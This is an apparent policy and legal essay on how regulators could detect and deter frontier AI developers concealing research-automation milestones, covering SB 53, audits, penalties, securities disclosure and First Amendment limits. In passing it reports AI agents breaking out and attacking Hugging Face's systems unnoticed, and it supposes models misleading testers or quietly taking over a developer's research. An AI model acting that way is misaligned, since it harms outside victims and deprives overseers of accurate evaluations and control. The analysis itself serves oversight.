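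METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic comes closest to an embedded audit of automated research, and it gave Cotra grounds to question the company's own reading of its threshold. But the assessment required Anthropic's consent, and a company with something to hide could refuse.

On December 7, 2026, California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would have the state assign embedded evaluators to large developers. Developers would also have to assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk before using it internally, according to her office's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* page (2026). The bill would treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *RTFB*, so evaluators would have a clear reason to ask how much of a developer's research AI does.

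Governor Newsom had also signed legislation on independent audits by mid-September, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). A bipartisan House bill from July proposes audits of frontier developers, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). It is less clear who would conduct these audits. Brundage's auditing institute had raised $7.5 million when it launched and was aiming for $13 million, enough for a staff of 14.

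### Signatures, computing records and surveys

Under the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive and finance chief of a listed company must certify its financial reports, and can face up to 20 years in prison if they wilfully certify a false one. Signing a milestone report would give an executive a personal reason to ask which version the team tested and whether anyone disagreed with the result, although the signature itself would reveal nothing. Requiring a signature would help against concealment and self-serving readings of the rule, but not if the model's behaviour during testing had misled the testers.

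Records of computing use are harder to dispute. They show when a training run ended, when hundreds of staff started using a model and how much computing power went into testing it. If researchers routinely let a model spend $200 of computing on a task but the official test allowed only $5, an auditor could suspect weak elicitation from the logs alone. Someone would still have to rerun the test to find out what the model could achieve with the extra $195.

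An anonymous staff survey could also help auditors decide where to look. Bodkin and colleagues count staff views among the lagging signs of automation, which makes surveys a poor early warning. But if most researchers say a model does the bulk of their work and the company last reported that it can't, the regulator has good reason to ask about the discrepancy. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has proposed a value at which its published automation figures would trigger limits, so outsiders have no threshold to hold the companies to.

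The easiest way to detect underreporting is to compare old reports with later system cards. Readers could tell this way that Anthropic's February risk report had left out Mythos. The check doesn't work for a model the company never releases. A mismatch also doesn't prove underreporting, since the model may have improved between the two documents.

### The compliance record so far

In 2025 the relevant commitments were mostly voluntary. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available that March and published its model card about three weeks later. TIME reported in August that 60 British lawmakers had accused the company of breaking a promise it made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Google said it was keeping its commitments. Anyone could see the delay because the public was already using the model, but no regulator had a rule to enforce.

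The first alleged breach of SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own safety framework required, as Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk, and the Midas Project read the framework as requiring protections against misaligned behaviour at that level. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the protections applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. It admitted that it had no definitive test of that ability and had relied on proxy tests and its own experts to conclude that the model lacked it.

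A dispute over an unreported milestone would probably look like this one. The argument was about how to read a sentence and whether a substitute test was good enough; nobody accused OpenAI of faking a score. The Midas Project also pointed out that OpenAI's previous, weaker model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Outsiders could have this argument only because OpenAI had published both the framework and the system card. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no fine appears to have followed.

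Hugging Face detected and stopped the July attack on its systems days before OpenAI connected it to its own models, according to KQED. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) relays a Reuters report that OpenAI did not notice what its agent was doing until well after the attack was over. Until then, OpenAI could not have reported the incident, however honest it was.

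OpenAI then disclosed the attack voluntarily, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The Institute for Progress is more confident than Bauer-Kahan's office that SB 53 did not apply. The office says it is unclear whether any of the past year's incidents met the reporting threshold. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers the gap a mistake. In August OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation.

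The visible enforcement came from states other than California. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) sent OpenAI a letter on behalf of a multi-state coalition on August 4, and the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena on August 24. Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had been building an AI accountability programme since at least February, but his investigation at the time concerned sexualised images.

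*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as trusting companies to manage risk while public bodies verify their claims. It also calls for stronger outside assessment and fuller incident reports in California. So far, the verification has come mainly from a watchdog that compared published documents and a victim that noticed an attack. Neither would help much if a model quietly took over its developer's research, because there would be no published document to check and no victim outside the company.

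### Overdue results from drug trials

American clinical trials are a good test of what happens when a law requires self-reporting and breaches are easy to see. Sponsors of many trials must register them publicly and post the results within a year of completion. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked 4,209 trials whose results were due in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*. Sponsors had posted results for 41% of the trials on time and 64% in total, leaving more than 1,500 without posted results. The law allowed fines of over $10,000 a day, but the Food and Drug Administration had not imposed any.

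The researchers could find these violations without inspectors or informants because each trial already had a public entry with a completion date, which made missing results easy to spot. AI developers have no comparable register of internal models. If they had to tell a regulator, in confidence, when staff started using each new model, the regulator could at least see that an assessment was overdue when a developer hid a milestone. A company could still leave a model off the list, which is harder to do with a drug trial because medical journals generally refuse to publish unregistered trials.

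Drug companies complied more often than universities and other non-commercial sponsors, which is mildly encouraging for a rule aimed at large AI companies. But most sponsors missed the deadline even though anyone could see that they had, and the most likely reason is that no one was fined.

### What it would take to make hiding a milestone unprofitable

SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. An earlier version set the maximum at $10 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Suppose California added a duty to report milestones and kept the current penalty. A company that cared only about money would stay silent whenever

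gain from secrecy > chance of detection × fine

Keeping a milestone secret for a month might plausibly gain a company $20 million, by slightly extending its lead or postponing a fight with regulators. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about nine hours. Suppose the company has 20 internal models and has hidden a milestone reached by one of them. An auditor who retests four models at random has a 20% chance of picking the right one, provided the company has listed all 20.

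The expected fine is then $200,000, a hundredth of the gain. Certain detection would raise it only to $1 million, so better detection alone would not make underreporting unprofitable. At the same detection rate, the fine would have to be at least $100 million to offset the gain.

The table compares other penalties. Moran's federal bill would allow a penalty of $2 million for each day of a continuing violation. The vetoed SB 1047 would have capped fines at 10% of the cost of computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The last two rows show those maximums for a model that cost $1 billion to train.

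| Penalty | Maximum fine for 30 days' silence | Expected fine at 20% detection | Detection rate at which silence stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 as enacted | $1 million | $0.2 million | None |
| SB 53, earlier version | $10 million | $2 million | None |
| Moran's bill | $60 million | $12 million | 33% |
| 10% of computing cost | $100 million | $20 million | 20% |
| 30% of computing cost | $300 million | $60 million | 7% |

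Under Moran's bill, the auditor alone would not deter a company from staying silent. If whistleblowers independently added a 20% chance of detection to the auditor's 20%, the combined chance would be 36% (1 − 0.8 × 0.8), and the expected fine would slightly exceed the gain from silence. But courts rarely impose the maximum fine, and the gain could easily be more than $20 million. If it were $200 million, only the largest fine in the table could deter the company, and only if the chance of detection were at least 67%.

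Getting caught can cost a company more than the fine. At SB 53's maximum fine and a 20% detection rate, the company would also stop gaining from silence if exposure cost it another $99 million in lost customers, lawsuits or market value. That is about 0.02% of the value of a $500 billion company. Bad publicity could therefore deter concealment far more than the fine does, but only if the public hears about the violation. A confidential reporting system would lose most of this effect unless the regulator had to publish its penalties.

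IAPS's summary of *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests penalties for negligent as well as deliberate misreporting. These would apply to careless testers whom SB 53's good-faith exemption may protect. For a voluntary system, the summary suggests that developers pay a deposit in advance and get it back in stages as they take part in good faith. If the system were mandatory, a $100 million deposit would match the fine in the example, and the regulator would already hold the money.

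Large penalties for hiding a test result also make it more attractive to skip the test. A company that faces a $100 million fine for concealing a milestone and a $1 million fine for not testing would do better not to test. The two penalties need to be about the same size.

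## What securities, trade secret and speech law allow

A company facing a $100 million fine for not disclosing a milestone would have good reason to challenge the reporting duty in court. It could argue that the duty takes its trade secrets without payment or forces it to speak. Securities law already requires developers that sell shares to the public to tell investors certain things.

### Silence and half-truths

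American securities law does not require companies to reveal everything an investor would like to know. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a manufacturer had falsely denied three times that it was in merger talks. The Supreme Court held that a company may not mislead investors but may stay silent unless it has a specific duty to disclose. Saying "no comment" generally counts as silence.

*Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) further reduced companies' legal risk from staying silent. Macquarie owned terminals that stored a high-sulphur fuel oil, and shareholders sued because it had not discussed an international rule that would sharply limit the fuel's use. The Supreme Court unanimously held that shareholders cannot sue over a pure omission under Rule 10b-5(b), a central antifraud rule, even if another regulation required the company to disclose the information. They can sue over a half-truth, a statement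 that misleads because of what it leaves out.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can punish a company that omits a required disclosure. Buyers of its securities can also sue under a different law if a registration statement, such as an S-1, leaves out a required material fact.

A listed developer could often legally say nothing about an unreleased model that did most of its research. But its legal position would be weak if it told investors that its progress depended on hiring scarce engineers and didn't mention the model. Warning that something might happen is also risky if it already has. In 2023 a federal appeals court let investors sue Facebook for warning that outsiders might misuse people's data, when the company allegedly knew that Cambridge Analytica already had. The Supreme Court took the case and then dismissed it without deciding it.

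### When an unreleased model is material

Information is material if a reasonable investor would very likely consider it important. Under *Basic*, courts must weigh the probability of an event that may never happen against its size relative to the whole company.

Suppose an unreleased model has a 20% chance of automating most of a developer's research, and success would add $375 billion to the value of a company worth $1.5 trillion. The expected gain is

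0.20 × $375 billion = $75 billion

or 5% of the company's value. No percentage settles the matter, though SEC staff guidance on accounting errors accepts 5% as a starting point. At a parent company worth $4 trillion, the same expected gain is less than 2%. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, might therefore treat as immaterial a milestone that would be material for a company that only does AI.

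If the milestone also had a 15% chance of provoking a government halt that cost the company $500 billion, the expected loss would be $75 billion, cancelling out the equal expected gain. Investors would still want to know about the milestone, and a court would probably consider the gain and the loss separately.

A company couldn't treat test results as immaterial just because they were uncertain. In *Matrixx v. Siracusano* (2011), the Supreme Court held that reports that a cold remedy destroyed people's sense of smell could be material even without statistical significance.

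Anthropic's S-1 would make it hard to argue that automated research is immaterial to the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as making recursive self-improvement the core business plan and as claiming that the company will lose to its rivals without it. The filing also warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon, and Dario Amodei’s reputation*. But the company has to disclose a material fact only if it has a duty to do so or if omitting the fact would make its other statements misleading.

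### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft registration statement on June 1 (Anthropic, 2026) and published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26. Its shares began trading on November 19 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). The sale raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

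OpenAI also filed a confidential draft for an IPO with the SEC, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). OpenAI announced the filing in June because it expected a leak, and it had not decided when to list, according to Telecompaper's *OpenAI submits confidential filing for IPO*. By late October, the commentator Michael Parekh (2026) wrote in *AI: Anthropic’s S-1* that the listing was expected in 2027. While the draft stays confidential, outsiders can't see what it contains about unreleased models.

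Anthropic changed its filing three times before the listing, and the changes came close to a milestone report. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) shows that the November 2 warning about "imminently" meeting the company's research threshold rested on internal estimates and expectations for future models. On November 10, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026).

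This is roughly the announcement that Ball and Kokotajlo wanted, in a document that Anthropic had to file to sell shares. It was not a very good one, because it took up part of a paragraph in a long prospectus, and Zinner found no separate announcement two days later. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. A day earlier, it had published a system card for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which it did not think had met the threshold.

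Anthropic did not explain another change, but a lawyer who had read the Facebook case would have recommended it to avoid a half-truth. The October version warned that Anthropic might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. The November 2 version added that this had already happened.

How much a company must say about its doubts is harder to settle. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judges it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Anthropic's public report in August gave the acceleration as "less than a factor of 2", while METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version.

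A statement such as "we have not met the threshold" is partly an opinion. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement isn't false just because it turns out to be wrong, but can mislead if the company omits important facts about its basis. A developer that knew an outside evaluator seriously disagreed would be wise to disclose the disagreement.

### What changes when a developer lists its shares

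A developer with publicly traded shares must follow Regulation FD (fair disclosure), which bars companies from giving material information to selected investors or analysts without also making it public. If an executive selectively discloses such information on purpose, the company must publish it at the same time. If the disclosure is accidental, the company generally has 24 hours from when a senior official learns of it, or until the next day's trading opens in New York if that is later.

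Before its listing, Anthropic could tell a few large investors about an internal model without telling the public. Now, under Regulation FD, a private remark to fund managers could force a public announcement. But the rule covers disclosures to market professionals and shareholders who are likely to trade, not to regulators, and it exempts disclosures to people who agree to keep the information confidential. A listed developer can still file a confidential report or brief an auditor.

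Nasdaq's rules come closer to a general duty to disclose. Except in unusual circumstances, a listed company must promptly publish material information that could be expected to affect its share price. Nasdaq lets a company wait if it can keep the matter confidential and early disclosure would harm its legitimate business aims, and both conditions hold for many unreleased models. Nasdaq enforces this rule itself, and its most severe penalty is delisting.

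Insider trading law may encourage disclosure. Employees who know about a material milestone can't sell their shares until the public knows too, and the company can't safely sell new shares. Keeping the milestone secret for long could therefore become unpopular with employees whose wealth is mostly in shares.

The scheduled reports are slower. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) classifies the company as a "non-accelerated filer", which gives it 90 days after the end of the year to file its annual report. The first would be due on March 31, 2027.

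### Trade secrets and compensation

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 covers almost any business or technical information if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it is valuable because rivals don't know it and can't easily work it out. A new training method would usually qualify.

The bare fact that a model has a capability has a weaker claim to trade secret protection. The legal definition is broad enough to include it, but the fact is worth little if leading rivals already expect the milestone, and companies often announce such facts themselves. Anthropic drew a sensible line between a milestone and a secret when it redacted most of METR's best evidence but not its main conclusions. A developer that had voluntarily drawn that line would struggle to convince a judge that the milestone was also a trade secret.

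If a law forces a company to publish a trade secret, the Fifth Amendment may require the government to pay for it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under that amendment. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency test data when applying to sell pesticides. From 1972 to 1978, the law guaranteed protection for trade secrets in such data, so disclosing them could be a taking. After 1978, the law allowed the agency to disclose much of the data, and a company that applied knowing this had accepted the possibility of disclosure.

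Monsanto got permission to sell its pesticides under that bargain, but a developer that never releases a model gets nothing comparable. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a special benefit that the government could exchange for part of the crop. A disclosure duty that covers internal use may therefore be more open to a takings claim than one tied to release, if it requires disclosing real trade secrets.

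Courts could strike down a requirement to publish detailed reports, as happened with a Massachusetts tobacco law. The state required cigarette makers to list each brand's ingredients and allowed officials to publish the lists if this could reduce health risks. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the federal appeals court in Boston ruled that the law was an uncompensated taking, although the judges in the majority disagreed about the reasoning. Federal law required ingredient lists that named neither the company nor the brand, which is close to Ball and Kokotajlo's anonymous option.

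California's AB 2013 requires AI developers to publish a summary of their training data. xAI argued that this took its trade secrets and compelled its speech, but in March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law, partly because xAI had described its secrets too generally. The ruling was preliminary, and a company that identified a specific method might do better.

### Compelled speech

The First Amendment protects companies from being forced to speak, but courts are lenient toward rules that require a business to disclose facts about what it sells. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio require lawyers who advertised "no win, no fee" services to add that losing clients might still owe costs. Courts generally uphold such a rule if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and the rule reasonably serves a legitimate purpose without being too burdensome.

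In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court refused to apply the lenient test to a California law that required pregnancy centres opposed to abortion to post notices about state-funded services, including abortion. It reasoned that the notices were not about the centres' own services and that abortion was a controversial subject.

In 2024, the federal appeals court that covers California applied stricter tests to two reporting laws and held that both probably violated the First Amendment. The law in *X Corp. v. Bonta* required social media companies to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and extremism. The court reasoned that this made companies take positions on contested questions. The law in *NetChoice v. Bonta* required companies to report how their online products might harm children. Those reports went to the attorney general on request, not to the public,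 so confidentiality does not remove the First Amendment problem.

The wording of a milestone report matters a great deal under these cases. "The model scored 85% on this test" is a fact about the company's own work, while "The model could cause a catastrophe" is an opinion on a disputed subject. A law that compels such an opinion may have to pass strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling purpose and the least restrictive means. Few laws meet this standard, which is one more reason to base a disclosure trigger on permissions, computing power or a measured lead over public models. The company could still choose to add its views about the danger.

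Even a factual report might not get the lenient test from *Zauderer*, because that case concerned services on offer and an unreleased model isn't for sale. The government would reply that businesses have long had to file factual reports with regulators, and that national security is a much stronger reason than most. I think the government would probably win if the law required only a short factual notice, but the question is open. No court appears to have ruled on SB 53 yet.

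### Keeping a confidential filing confidential

Anyone can request a federal agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act. Exemption 4 lets the agency withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Many courts used to require proof that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader* (2019), a case about a South Dakota newspaper's request for the amount each shop received in food stamps. It held that information is confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same.

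A milestone report filed under a promise of secrecy should meet this standard easily. Federal employees who disclose trade secrets without legal authority commit a crime, and a company can sue to stop an agency from releasing its filing. A report to Congress is less secure because, although the Act doesn't apply to Congress, the Constitution protects members from lawsuits over what they reveal in a hearing.

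SB 53 exempts incident reports, employees' reports and internal-use summaries from California's public records law. The exemption doesn't cover milestone reports, so lawmakers would have to add them. Developers may redact trade secrets from the documents they publish, but they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the unredacted text for five years.

These exemptions stop records requests, but shareholders who sued a developer could still ask a judge to make it produce its own copy of a confidential report. If the company had told a regulator in June that a model had automated its research, then told investors in July that a model might do so some day, the report would be evidence that it had misled them.

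### Powers the federal government already has

The Federal Trade Commission could act soonest. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it order companies to file special reports about their business, even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. It used this power in January 2024 to question Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about their AI partnerships. Sending the same questions to ten or more companies normally requires clearance from the White House budget office, but there are fewer than ten frontier developers. The commission cannot legally publish trade secrets, though it could release a summary that doesn't identify the companies.

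Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, the basis for the abandoned 2024 Commerce proposal, lets the President demand information from industry and makes refusal a crime. It generally protects information that companies ask to keep confidential. The power lapses unless Congress periodically renews this part of the Act. A developer could also argue that a law for surveying defence industries doesn't cover continuous reports on commercial AI. That argument has been stronger since 2024, when the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes.

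The SEC could add AI milestones to the events that require a Form 8-K, as it did for cyberattacks. It would have to complete a full rulemaking and show that investors needed the information, and the rule would not cover OpenAI until it went public. Congressional committees can already subpoena developers for a legitimate legislative purpose, such as drafting an AI law. But a subpoena provides information about only one point in time, and a committee would have to know when to issue one.

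### Which design is most exposed

The table ranks the four designs from least to most legal exposure. It assumes that each report states facts and leaves opinions about risk up to the company.

| Design | Trade secret claim | Speech claim | Securities risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential filing | Weak, if the agency keeps it secret | Weak | Highest, because insiders know what investors don't |
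| Anonymous public statement | Weak | Weak, because the government makes the announcement | High, because investors may guess the wrong company |
| Bare public statement with the company's name | Weak to moderate | Moderate | Low, because everyone learns at once |
| Detailed public report | Strong, unless the company can redact its methods | Strongest, because there is more for a court to call controversial | Moderate, because more statements could be wrong |

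An anonymous statement ranks just behind a confidential filing because it requires the same filing, followed by publication. The developer could also lose its anonymity if it is a listed company and rumours moved its shares, because Nasdaq could press it to clarify them and a truthful answer would identify it.

Ranking the options by securities risk alone would roughly reverse the overall order, but companies can manage that risk by restricting employees' trading and choosing their words carefully. They can't undo the publication of a training method, so a detailed report ranks last even though it leaves investors best informed.

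The legal difference between requiring a confidential filing and requiring a minimal public statement is fairly small. A statute that required a company to publish the date, the test and the result, but let it keep its methods private, would have a good chance of surviving a court challenge. Lawmakers who prefer confidential reports would need a better reason than trade secret or free speech law.
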